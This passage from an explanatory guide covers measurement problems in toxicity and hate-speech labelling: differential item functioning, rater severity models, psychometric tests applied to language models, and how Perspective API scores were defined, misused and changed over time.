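This is an example of differential item functioning (DIF). Wallin and Huang (2026), in *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance*, define it for people who take a test: those with the same level of the trait but from different groups have systematically different chances of endorsing an item. DIF is uniform if only the difficulty differs and non-uniform if the discrimination does. The table shows the chance of a flag for three versions of an item:

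| Toxicity of the comment | $a=1,\ b=0$ | $a=1,\ b=1$ | $a=2,\ b=0$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −1 | 27% | 12% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 88% |

Raising the difficulty lowers the chance of a flag at every level of toxicity. Raising the discrimination lowers it for mild comments and increases it for toxic ones. These two changes can cancel out in a mixed set of comments, so two groups can have the same overall flag rate even though the item's difficulty and discrimination differ between them.

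### The Mantel–Haenszel test by hand

The Mantel–Haenszel test is a simple way to look for DIF and needs no fitted curve. The statisticians Mantel and Haenszel devised it for studies of disease, and Holland and Thayer brought it into educational testing in the 1980s.

The test compares the groups within bands of similar toxicity. Suppose an item flags 40% of the comments in a lower band and 64% in an upper band, whatever their topic. If three quarters of the comments about Islam and a quarter of those about football fall in the upper band, the item will flag 58% of the comments about Islam and 46% of those about football. Within each band, it flags both topics at the same rate, so none of this 12-point gap is DIF.

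Now suppose the research group wants to test the item "Is this comment contemptuous?" It places comments in bands according to the answers to the other nine items, and gets these results from 100 comments per topic in each band:

| Band | Islam: flagged / not flagged | Football: flagged / not flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lower | 60 / 40 | 40 / 60 |
| Upper | 80 / 20 | 64 / 36 |

In the lower band, the odds of a flag are 60/40 = 1.5 for Islam and 40/60 = 0.67 for football, so the odds ratio is 2.25. In the upper band they are 80/20 = 4 and 64/36 = 1.78, and the ratio is again 2.25. The Mantel–Haenszel formula combines the bands, dividing each product by the 200 comments in its band:

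$$\frac{\frac{60\times60}{200}+\frac{80\times36}{200}}{\frac{40\times40}{200}+\frac{20\times64}{200}}=\frac{18+14.4}{8+6.4}=2.25$$

If topic made no difference, we would expect the item to flag 122 comments about Islam, 50 in the lower band and 72 in the upper band. It flagged 140. The test statistic is 13.5, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) converts the odds ratio to its "delta" scale by multiplying the natural logarithm of the ratio by −2.35. The result here is −1.9, and its sign depends only on which group comes first. ETS classifies DIF as large if the absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. This item meets both conditions, though it only narrowly meets the second.

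The test works best for uniform DIF. If an item is too strict in one band and too lenient in another, the two odds ratios can average out to about 1.

Even large DIF can reflect a real difference between groups rather than a fault in the item. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), Maeda and Lu trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 school test items in English and mathematics. Many of the words associated with DIF belonged to minor sub-topics that the test was meant to cover. A group of pupils may know less about one sub-topic than their overall score suggests. Similarly, toxic comments about Islam might really be more contemptuous, and less threatening, than toxic comments about football. The research group would have to read the flagged comments to find out whether the DIF came from a real difference of this kind or from the effect of the topic on the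 item.

### Adding the raters to the equation

So far the models have had no separate term for the raters. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, added one in a study of 50,070 social media comments, which 11,143 US crowd workers rated on ten components of hate speech. They used the many-facet Rasch model:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{answer }k)}{P(\text{answer }k-1)}=\theta-(\delta+\alpha+\tau_k)$$

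The left side is the log odds that a rater, answering one item about one comment, chooses answer $k$ rather than the next lower answer. $\theta$ is how hateful the comment is, and $\delta$ is the difficulty of the item. A question about violence might require a more hateful comment to get the same answer as a question about insults. $\alpha$ is the rater's severity, and $\tau_k$ is the extra difficulty of moving up to answer $k$. Every item has the same discrimination in this model, unlike in the two-parameter model.

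"Severity" is a confusing name here because a rater with a higher value flags less. The model subtracts severity, so that rater needs a more hateful comment before choosing a higher answer. For example, if the other terms add up to 1 on a yes-or-no item, a rater with a severity of 0 says yes 73% of the time, and one with a severity of 1 says yes 50% of the time.

The model can correct for how easily each rater is offended, so that a comment doesn't seem harmless just because its raters were hard to offend. But the raters' assignments must overlap, because otherwise high scores could come from either a hateful batch of comments or an easily offended rater. Kennedy and colleagues gave each worker six comments from a reference set and 20 others, and put each non-reference comment into four batches, so that the workers' assignments formed a network.

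Under this model, two raters with very different severities should give different answers, and both can still fit the model perfectly. Kennedy and colleagues therefore look for consistency within each rater more than agreement between raters. Kappa alone doesn't show whether the low agreement among Röttger and colleagues' descriptive raters came from carelessness or from consistent raters with different thresholds.

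However, the equation gives each rater a single severity for all comments, so it would misdescribe someone who tolerates most insults but not insults to their own religion. That rater's judgements show DIF between groups of comments, and the model would need another term to represent it.

### Anchors, single labels and small samples

The Mantel–Haenszel example used nine items to decide which comments were equally toxic. That works only if the nine items, taken together, are invariant. Items that researchers trust in this way are called anchors. Relying on them is circular, because researchers have to assume that some items are free of DIF before they can test the others.

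More data can't solve this. For any shift $s$ and any positive stretch $c$,

$$a(\theta-b)=ac\left(\frac{\theta-s}{c}-\frac{b-s}{c}\right)$$

so moving or stretching the toxicity scale for one group, and adjusting the items to match, leaves every probability the same. If comments about Islam are one unit more toxic and all ten items are fair, the answers will look exactly as they would if the comments were no more toxic and every item were one unit too easy for them.

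A few good anchors are enough to fix the scale. In *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993) explain that comparing mood ratings from Minnesota and China on a common scale requires full or partial invariance. When nobody knows which items are good anchors, Wallin and Huang assume that most are. Their method penalises differences between groups, which favours solutions where only a few items have differential item functioning. Researchers can also use it to look for groups that were not identified in advance, but they then have to work out what those groups are.

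The assumption is risky for safety labels. A rater who reacts badly to the word "Muslim" will probably do so on most questions. If nine of the ten items were too easy by the same amount for comments about Islam, a method that assumes few items differ would tend to treat those nine as anchors and report the one fair item as faulty. Wallin and Huang advise caution when DIF is widespread.

Safety researchers can keep the content fixed, which is harder to do in school testing. Two groups of raters can judge the same comments, and those comments can serve as anchors as long as toxicity depends only on the text and not on the reader. For a classifier or an LLM judge, researchers can change one word of the text and run the model again, as Yue did with "you" and "they".

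A bigger practical obstacle is that many datasets contain only one yes-or-no label, so each group provides a single number, the share of yeses. A share of 27% could come from comments with toxicity 0 and an item with difficulty 1, or from comments with toxicity −1 and an item with difficulty 0.

Padgett (2026), in *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing*, proposes a way to test single questions for differential item functioning (DIF), which researchers previously could not do. The method treats the answer categories as slices of a hidden normal distribution and estimates a mean and a discrimination for each group, penalizing differences between groups. Padgett suggests looking more closely at any group whose mean is at least 0.255 from the overall average, a difference large enough to move a probability from 50% to 60%.

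Padgett tried the method on a question about happiness asked in many countries, and Indonesia was among those outside the limits. Padgett acknowledges that the result doesn't show whether Indonesians are happier or just give higher answers to such questions. The method can therefore identify groups worth investigating, but it can't separate DIF from a real difference, and Padgett recommends using several items wherever possible.

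Small samples cause a different error. Suppose the research group had only 25 comments per topic in each band instead of 100, with the same percentages flagged. The odds ratio would still be 2.25, but the test statistic would fall from 13.5 to 2.8, which is not significant. This result would not be evidence of invariance. The groups of most concern are often the smallest, and toxic comments are rare. At the 8% rate in the invented dataset, 100 random comments about a small religious minority would include only about eight toxic ones.

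### Human tests given to language models

Researchers have given language models personality questionnaires, intelligence tests and professional exams, and have often described the results in human terms. Sühr and colleagues argue against this practice. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. A test's loadings are estimated from the answers of a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and may not hold for a language model.

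For example, the statement that one "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" is supposed to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its standardised loading on that trait was 0.60, so the trait explained 36% of the variation in answers. When Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the whole questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6% of the variation.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because standardised loadings also shrink when a group varies little on the trait, and 100 runs of one model may be much more alike than 470 people. If the runs had about an eighth of the human variance in open-mindedness, an item that worked identically in both groups would have a loading of about 0.25 among the runs. GPT-4 never changed its answer to 18 of the 60 items, which is a sign of such uniformity. However, Sühr and colleagues report that invariance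 also failed in earlier experiments that created more variation, for instance by giving the model personas.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, provide stronger evidence. They compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a questionnaire that contains both direct and reversed items. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Across people, average answers to the two kinds of neuroticism item correlated at −0.82. Across models the correlation was +0.68, meaning that models that agreed more with one kind tended to agree more with the other.

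Meyer and colleagues model the answers using a trait and a response bias, which pushes a respondent towards one end of the scale whatever the question. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two kinds of item, the bias accounts for $(1+\rho)/2$ of the systematic variation between respondents. For neuroticism, that share is 9% in people and 84% in language models. In the factor model, this means that each language model has its own intercept.

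The usual reliability checks don't catch this bias. On questionnaires with few or no reversed items, Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of reliability, was 0.85 to 0.96 for the models' answers. On balanced questionnaires, the answers were no longer consistent. Proprietary models had less bias than open ones, but still more than the average person. A safety questionnaire in which "yes" is always the dangerous answer would have the same weakness, and rewriting half of its questions so that "no" is the dangerous answer would be a simple way to check.

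Scores can also fail to predict what a model does. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match the models' behaviour in practical tasks, and were sometimes negatively correlated with it. So a low score on a sexism questionnaire is poor evidence that a model will treat women fairly.

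Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) had better results in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They gave 18 models two personality tests, using 1,250 combinations of short biographies and instructions. For some models, mainly larger ones trained to follow instructions, the scores were reliable and the two tests agreed. Personalities the researchers specified in the prompt also showed up in the social media posts the models wrote.

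These findings are compatible with Meyer and colleagues', because Serapio-García and colleagues varied the character a model played, while Meyer and colleagues compared models in their default state. A model can play an extravert convincingly on two tests without having a comparable level of extraversion when it has no assigned role.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, also study role-playing. They argue that invariance is too strict a standard because human populations often fail it too, and they cite a study across countries in which the factor model for extraversion and openness generally fitted less well than the usual standard requires. They prefer to check whether simulated people's traits change with age as real people's do. That is a reasonable way to track gradual improvement in the simulations. But when invariance fails between two countries,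 psychologists can't simply compare the countries' average scores, and the same restriction applies to models.

Another response is to keep the human construct but change the test. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes one project that inferred models' values from free text and another that added detailed scenarios to a personality test. Both recovered much of the structure that psychological theory predicts. These results support Sühr and colleagues' criticism of unadapted tests, but also suggest some human constructs may be usable for models.

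Rathkopf and Millière, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn against the opposite mistake of denying that a model is competent just because it solves a problem differently from a person. A model that answers difficult chemistry questions correctly is competent at answering them, whether or not it has anything like human intelligence. The statistical tools can also be useful for models. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab, IRT fits AI benchmark results well because, like exam results, they consist of right and wrong answers to items of varying difficulty. Sühr and colleagues accept benchmarks as a way to rank models, but point out that the measurements may not be invariant even between two language models if their developers trained them on different data.

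## Labels collected for one concept and used for another

Tests of measurement invariance assume that the construct being measured stays the same, but many people who reuse safety labels change it, for instance by using a rudeness score to measure hatred or danger.

Perspective API, a free tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores the toxicity of text from 0 to 1, is the best-documented example. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day, and researchers have used it to study politicians, news programmes and chatbots. Jigsaw will close it at the end of 2026. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw published far more about Perspective than its commercial competitors did about their tools, so its long list of known faults doesn't show that it was worse than those tools.

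### What Jigsaw asked its raters

Jigsaw's project began after its staff met women whom the Gamergate harassment campaign had tried to silence. According to *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), Jigsaw then presented abuse as a threat to participation, citing a survey in which 27% of American internet users said they had chosen not to post something after seeing someone harassed.

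Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is both "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

The raters who labelled the training data used a looser definition. Their instructions, which Rieder and Skop quote, describe a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". A rater could call a comment toxic if it met either condition. Suppose that of 100 comments, 10 are both rude and likely to drive someone away. Another 15 are only rude, such as friends swearing at each other about football, and 5 are polite but likely to drive someone away, such as a courteous argument that women shouldn't vote. The public definition requires both conditions, so it covers 10 of these comments, while the raters' definition covers 30.

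The real gap may be smaller, because "otherwise" suggests that rudeness is itself one way of driving people away. Jigsaw also used different wording in different projects. The raters in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* got the definition that joins the two conditions, and slides on Data Council's website show similar wording for Civil Comments. Merging these datasets with Perspective's training labels therefore puts labels based on two different definitions in the same "toxicity" column.

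Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that toxic comments reliably drive people away. They cite a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues in which people spent less time on social media after the researchers removed toxic content from their feeds. Toxic comments may still drive some people away, since a quarrel can entertain most readers and make its target leave. So whether a comment meets the second condition depends on the reader, and Jigsaw's raters had to guess at this from outside the discussion.

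One of Perspective's experimental scores, "likely to reject", is based on moderation at a single newspaper. The *New York Times* gave Jigsaw 16 million comments, going back to 2007, along with its moderators' decisions. The moderators had tagged the comments to run a comment section, long before anyone planned to train a model on the tags. Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the newspaper, recalled that most rejected comments had the single tag "inflammatory" and that staff would probably have used finer tags if they had known how the tags would be used. Other news outlets now use the score to promote high-quality discussion, so they are judging comments partly by the *Times*'s reasons for rejecting them.

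### What a score of 0.7 means

Perspective scores each text without information about who wrote it, whom it addresses or what came before. "I know where you live" gets the same score from a friend offering a lift as from a stalker. Context can make people more or less likely to judge a comment toxic. In Yue's comparison, raters who saw the preceding comment called fewer replies toxic, whereas *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found that raters judged more comments toxic when they had context. Lowering or raising every score by a fixed amount would therefore not make up for the missing context.

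Jigsaw's toxicity score is easy to misread. Jigsaw's documentation describes it as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the text as toxic. *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (2024) accordingly takes a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" to mean that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalises the scores on a dataset in which half the texts are toxic. Toxic comments are rarer in real comment sections, and *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) gives a toxic share of 7.99% for the whole Civil Comments archive.

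Suppose a score of 0.7 does mean a 70% chance that a comment is toxic when half of all comments are. The odds are then 0.7 to 0.3. On a website where only 8% of comments are toxic, Bayes' rule changes the odds to

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.08}{0.92}\approx 0.20$$

which is a probability of about 17%. A score of 0.9 would correspond to about 44%. The calculation assumes that the website's toxic comments resemble Jigsaw's toxic examples, and its harmless comments Jigsaw's harmless ones, so the exact figures may be off. But the same score can clearly mean different things on two websites.

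Even a perfectly calibrated probability of this kind would not measure severity. Almost everyone recognises "You are an idiot" as rude, so it should get a high score, while a veiled threat can get a lower one because some readers miss it. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) compared Perspective's scores with survey participants' judgements. Perspective gave a low score to one comment that participants found toxic, which suggested solving a problem by putting "them" in an unventilated room with a hose from a car's exhaust pipe. When Jigsaw wanted severity labels for a public competition, it collected new ones by showing raters two comments and asking which was more toxic.

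The score isn't a probability of harm either, since polite text can also be dangerous.

Researchers nevertheless often convert the score into a yes-or-no label at a threshold of 0.7, though some have used 0.5 or 0.9. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), by Jigsaw's own researchers, warns that the choice of threshold "can drastically change results". Some conversions also change the concept being measured. *Toxic Bias* (2023) describes a study that counted comments as insulting if their identity-attack score was above 0.9.

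### What 241 papers used Perspective for

Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases, followed citations, and found 241 papers that use or study Perspective:

| Main use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---:|
| Comparing it with other classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering text before training a language model | 29 |
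| Criticising Perspective itself | 18 |

The split is approximate, because one person assigned the categories and an LLM used as a check agreed 80.3% of the time. Even so, well over half of the papers (140) used Perspective as a measuring tool, so its errors could directly affect their results.

The 83 comparisons validate the toxicity score less than their number suggests. A good result on a benchmark with hate speech labels shows that the score tracks hate speech. Benchmarks with toxicity labels usually take them from Jigsaw's own annotation scheme, so a good result there shows mainly that the model learned the scheme.

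Hartmann and colleagues also looked at whether the scores researchers used matched the concepts they were studying. They describe three patterns but don't count how often each occurs. Some researchers use the toxicity score to study toxic language, so the score and the concept match. Others acknowledge a mismatch, for example when they use the identity-attack score as a stand-in for hate speech. *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* acknowledges using toxicity as a proxy for incivility and suggests that future research measure incivility directly. The remaining papers study hate speech, incivility or chatbot safety but report toxicity scores without mentioning the difference. Hartmann and colleagues consider this the most serious problem because readers who don't know about the substitution can't allow for it.

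One of their examples is *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2023), which scored all 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress since 2009 and found that incivility rose by 23% over a decade. The criticism seems a little harsh here, because the researchers defined incivility as language that observers typically find rude or disrespectful (SPSP, *American Politicians Have Become Less Civil on Twitter Over Time*), which is close to what Perspective's raters labelled. The scores can support the claim that the tweets became ruder if Perspective works equally well on tweets from different years.

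Toxicity scores would not support the broader claim that politicians became less tolerant of their opponents. Pendzel, Lotan and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Multidimensional Political Incivility on Social Media*, had 13,000 political tweets labelled for both impoliteness and political intolerance, which political scientists treat as separate. "Shut up, you clown" is an example of impoliteness. A toxicity score is likely to miss intolerance that is politely worded, such as a courteous proposal to ban the opposing party.

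Agreement with another classifier is weak evidence that a classifier measures the right concept. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) introduces Perspective as a tool known for identifying hate speech, then uses it to measure the toxicity of tweets. Perspective's scores correlated 0.85 with those of Detoxify, an open classifier, and 0.72 with the highest score from OpenAI's moderation tool. Detoxify was trained on datasets published by Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, so the two classifiers would tend to agree even where Jigsaw's labels were a poor guide to hate speech. Campbell and Fiske asked for agreement between very different methods to avoid this problem. The OpenAI comparison is more independent, but it uses the highest of several category scores, so it is hard to tell which concept the two tools have in common.

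### Comparing toxicity scores with other human judgements

Better evidence comes from asking people to judge the concept a researcher wants to measure. Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) did this for political incivility in congressional tweets. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective's best F1 score against the human labels was 0.33. It would get this score if, for example, it found a third of the uncivil tweets and only a third of the tweets it flagged were uncivil.

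That was the best result at any threshold, and it may not be much better than flagging every tweet. If a share $p$ of the tweets is uncivil, flagging all of them gives an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, which is also 0.33 when $p$ is 20%. Perspective therefore did better than flagging everything only if fewer than 20% of the tweets were uncivil.

Perspective had mixed results on television news. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) compared its scores with people's ratings of American broadcasts and found a correlation of 0.51 for short segments and 0.29 for whole transcripts. The scores barely changed until the human rating reached six on a ten-point scale, so Perspective couldn't separate polite conversation from mild incivility, and a low score was poor evidence of civility. Only one snippet from the civil and borderline segments scored above 0.5, so a high score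 was good evidence of incivility. VentureBeat's *AI displays bias and inflexibility in civility detection, study finds* (2021) reports that there were only 51 transcripts, so the 0.29 correlation is imprecise.

Antisemitism fits within a broad definition of toxicity, as Mihaljević and Steffen note in *How toxic is antisemitism?* (2023), but toxicity labels can still miss it. They give an example about "occultist blood suckers" that has an average toxicity score of only 0.33 in a published dataset. A rater who doesn't know the old accusation that Jews drink blood may see an odd insult about nobody in particular. Hartmann and colleagues summarise the study as showing that Perspective detects antisemitism only at a very basic level. *Toxic Bias* also reports that people can lower a message's score substantially by using well-known antisemitic codes.

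Kennedy and colleagues compared two of Perspective's scores with their hate speech scale. The toxicity score had a correlation of 0.655 with the scale and accounted for about 43% of its variation. The identity-attack score had a correlation of 0.423 and accounted for about 18%. Models that Kennedy and colleagues trained on their own data had correlations between 0.82 and 0.84.

The identity-attack score's worse result is surprising, because its name sounds closer to hate speech. The scale probably explains some of this. It runs from calls for genocide through neutral remarks to counterspeech (replies that oppose hate speech) and expressions of support for a group. An identity-attack score should be close to zero for everything from neutral remarks onwards, so it can't be used to distinguish neutral remarks from counterspeech or support. Someone who only wanted to separate hateful comments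 from neutral ones might find it more useful than 0.423 suggests. Kennedy and colleagues' own models were also trained on the same raters and scale they were tested on, so the gap between 0.655 and 0.84 isn't due only to the difference between toxicity and hate speech.

Profanity accounts for many of the disagreements between Perspective and people. Kumar and colleagues sorted a sample of comments that Perspective scored high and participants rated low, and found that profanity explained 82% of them. A typical one was "Damn cultural colloquialisms being all complicated and stuff". Among comments that Perspective scored low and participants rated high, 39% were identity attacks and 17% were political attacks. These are percentages of the disagreements, so they don't give Perspective's overall error rate. They suggest that a researcher who uses the score to measure hate speech will tend to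 overcount swearing and undercount hatred expressed in clean language.

### New labels for new concepts

Researchers knew about the confusion well before Perspective closed. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2020 review by Vidgen and Derczynski as evidence that datasets and papers on abusive language commonly conflate toxicity and hate speech.

Some research groups responded by defining another concept and collecting labels for it. In *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations*, Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues had crowd workers label about 44,000 comments as healthy or unhealthy and mark attributes such as condescension, sarcasm and unfair generalisation. The group collected these new labels for a related concept even though one co-author, Lucas Dixon, a former chief scientist at Jigsaw, had helped build a well-known toxicity scorer.

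Chatbots made the mismatch larger. The reply "Exactly, I've always thought so" is friendly in most conversations but endorses racism when it answers a racist remark, and Perspective would score it without seeing that remark. *Full Instructions*, a guide to labelling chatbot conversations, therefore includes a question about a reply's stance towards offensive things said earlier. Later datasets, such as DiaSafety (2022) and ToxicChat (2023), also consist of conversations with AI systems. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for both, so even after the tool has closed, researchers can check how well a score designed for comments works on these conversations.

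Guard models, which came later, can take a written policy along with the text. A developer can use Llama Guard to check for weapons instructions directly instead of inferring danger from rudeness. Hartmann and colleagues object that this leaves the definition to whoever writes the prompt, and that people rarely keep track of prompt versions. The objection is fair, but if the policy is published, the next user can at least see what the label was supposed to mean.

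### When an imperfect proxy is good enough

A classifier built for a different concept can outperform one built for the right concept. Hartmann and colleagues cite Tonneau and colleagues' *HateDay* (2025), which tested hate speech detection on posts representative of a day on Twitter. Perspective, a toxicity classifier, performed very poorly in absolute terms but still beat the academic models designed to detect hate speech. Researchers often train hate speech models on data where hate is much more common than in everyday posts, and this may matter more than the name of the label. In *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies* (2025), however, Hanley and Durumeric outperformed Perspective with a toxicity model they trained for the study.

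Perspective scores also reflect some real differences between people. *Correlating Self-Report and Trace Data Measures of Incivility* (Hopp, Vargo and colleagues, 2020) found that people who admitted to being uncivil in political discussions online tended to write posts with higher Perspective scores. Dixon and another Perspective developer co-wrote the paper, but Perspective's agreement with self-reports is still more informative than its agreement with Detoxify, because self-reports are a very different kind of measure from a classifier's score.

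*Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to measure incivility, then repeated the analysis with Perspective for 234 parties in 26 countries. The repeat analysis reproduced the pattern of differences between parties, but not the trend over time or the link with a country's level of democracy. The paper attributes both failures to Perspective's known limitations, including low scores for toxic text in less widely used languages. That explanation is plausible, but the check is not very demanding if agreement counts as confirmation and disagreement counts against Perspective. It gives reasonable support to the comparison between parties and none to the other two findings.

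An imperfect proxy is most useful for deciding what people should look at first. Suppose a website receives 1,000 comments, 50 of them hateful, and a moderator has time to read 200. A random 200 would include about 10 hateful comments. If the 200 comments with the highest toxicity scores include 30 hateful ones, a moderator who reads those finds three times as many, even though the other 170 are not hateful. Most of Perspective's recommended uses are of this kind. Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation and against using the scores to judge a person's character.

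The same scores would not work for estimating how much hate speech the website has, because counting the top 200 comments would give four times the true number. The moderator would also be wrong to conclude that hateful comments usually contain insults, because the 20 hateful comments that the ranking missed are probably polite.

Comparing groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that the measure works the same way in each group. Otherwise, a forum whose members swear a lot may seem to contain more hate speech than it does. A researcher can correct for some errors of this kind by having people label a random sample, as long as they judge the concept in the research question. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) demonstrates this with Perspective's scores for 448,000 comments from Civil Comments. It uses 10,000 human labels to correct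 a statistical analysis that Perspective's mistakes would otherwise have biased.

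## Labels whose meaning changes over time

Comparing two years, like comparing two forums, requires a measuring instrument that works the same way in both. Published totals rarely show whether it did. If a platform takes down more hate speech this year than last, users may have posted more of it, but as *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) notes, the platform may also have moderated more or changed its policy.

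### What can change

Researchers use "drift" for several different changes. In the usual notation, $x$ is a piece of content, $y$ is its label, and $p$ is a share or probability. Suppose the research group with the invented dataset samples the same newspaper websites again in 2026 and finds that 11% of the comments are toxic, up from 8% in 2018.

The mix of content, $p(x)$, may have changed. If a fifth of the 2018 comments were about politics, and 20% of those were toxic compared with 5% of the rest, the overall toxicity rate was 8%. Doubling the share of political comments raises the overall rate to 11%, even if the rates for political and other comments stay the same.

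The share of harmful cases, $p(y)$, may have changed because a group of trolls arrived and posted more of the usual insults on every subject. This also changes what a classifier's flag means, just as a Perspective score of 0.7 means different things on two websites. If a classifier catches 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, 25% of its flags are right when 2% of comments are toxic, and 58% are right when 8% are toxic.

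People's judgement of the same content, $p(y \mid x)$, may also have changed. Finally, the labelling instrument may have changed, for example because a company retrained its classifier or a research group rewrote its guideline.

A simple check is to keep a fixed set of texts and score it again from time to time, but this detects only some of these changes:

| What changed | Example | Would re-scoring the 2018 comments show it? |
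|---|---|---|
| Mix of content, $p(x)$ | More comments about politics | No, because the set of comments is fixed |
| Share of harmful cases, $p(y)$ | Trolls post more insults on every subject | No, because the set of comments is fixed |
| Judgement of the same content, $p(y \mid x)$ | A joke nickname becomes a slur | Only if people judge the comments again, using the old guideline |
| The instrument | A company retrains its classifier | Yes, if the new version scores them |

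The fixed set also doesn't measure how well a classifier handles new slang. Comments from 2018 contain no slang from 2026, so a classifier could miss every new insult while its scores for the old comments stayed the same.

### A tool that changed without notice

The best-documented change in an instrument is the change in Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity. Researchers use RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from web pages, to test whether a language model continues a text in a toxic way. Its developers scored the sentences with Perspective in 2020, took 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, and split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation.

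In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) rescored the same texts in February 2023. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic (a score above 0.5) to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The paper reports a 49% fall in the number of toxic prompts, but its counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. Of the 25,000 whole sentences that had scored in the top quarter of the scale, only about 5,000 remained there.

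The texts were identical, so the difference came from Perspective. If one chatbot had written these prompts in 2020 and another had written the same words in 2023, two papers that each used the version of Perspective current at the time would together have shown chatbots' toxicity falling from 22% to 12%.

Something similar happened with UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic. The 2022 UDDIA paper compared its results with scores for older methods copied from a 2021 paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs, UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity (the highest score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts) dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the drop. UDDIA also looked worse relative to the older methods than it had in the original paper.

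Re-scoring only part of the data creates a different problem. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. Many scored their model's continuations with the current version of Perspective but sorted the prompts by their 2020 scores, so their "toxic" group included thousands of prompts that the newer version scored as non-toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the prompts as well, the models' measured toxicity rose, especially for toxic prompts, presumably because the milder prompts were no longer in that group.

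They also re-scored the toxicity test in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that adds new language models as they appear. HELM kept each model's original scores, so its table of 37 models mixed results from different versions of Perspective. After the re-scoring in April 2023, when HELM had been running for only about six months, 24 models changed rank for the share of toxic outputs. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd.

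The ranks make the change look larger than it was. Only 13 models had a different toxic share, and text-curie-001 rose 12 places because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. One Microsoft model dropped two places although its share stayed at 9.6%. The least toxic models stayed near the top. Anyone who used HELM to avoid the most toxic models would mostly have chosen well, but a claim that one model in the middle of the ranking was safer than the next could have depended on the month HELM tested it.

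Pozzobon and colleagues advise benchmark maintainers to keep a control set of texts and re-score it whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, the maintainers should re-score every earlier model too. Researchers should publish their models' outputs and the scoring date so that others can re-score the outputs later.

### After Perspective closes

That advice will soon be impossible to follow for Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. After that date, nobody will be able to rerun Perspective to check an old result or to score a new chatbot on the same scale.

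Hartmann and colleagues have tried to limit the loss by publishing Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. A developer who builds a replacement can score the same texts and see where the two tools disagree. The archive contains record identifiers and scores but not the texts, partly because some source datasets restrict access. Users have to get the texts from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

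The archive is a snapshot, so it can't restore the 2020 version of Perspective or show how the scores changed from year to year. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using it only for historical comparison and using human labels for new evaluations where possible. A replacement trained only to reproduce the archived scores would also reproduce Perspective's mistakes.

Switching to another company's tool may recreate the problem. OpenAI offers its moderation model under a name ending in "latest" and can change the model behind that name. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks, handles changes better because each test has a version number, which contributors must increase when they make a change that breaks comparability. Readers can use these numbers to see which results are comparable, although the numbers don't prevent drift.

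### How rare cases move a rater's threshold

People's standards can shift within an hour. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, with seven experiments on 342 Harvard students. In the first, 21 students saw 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, and decided whether each was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout, while for the other group that share fell in steps from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots.

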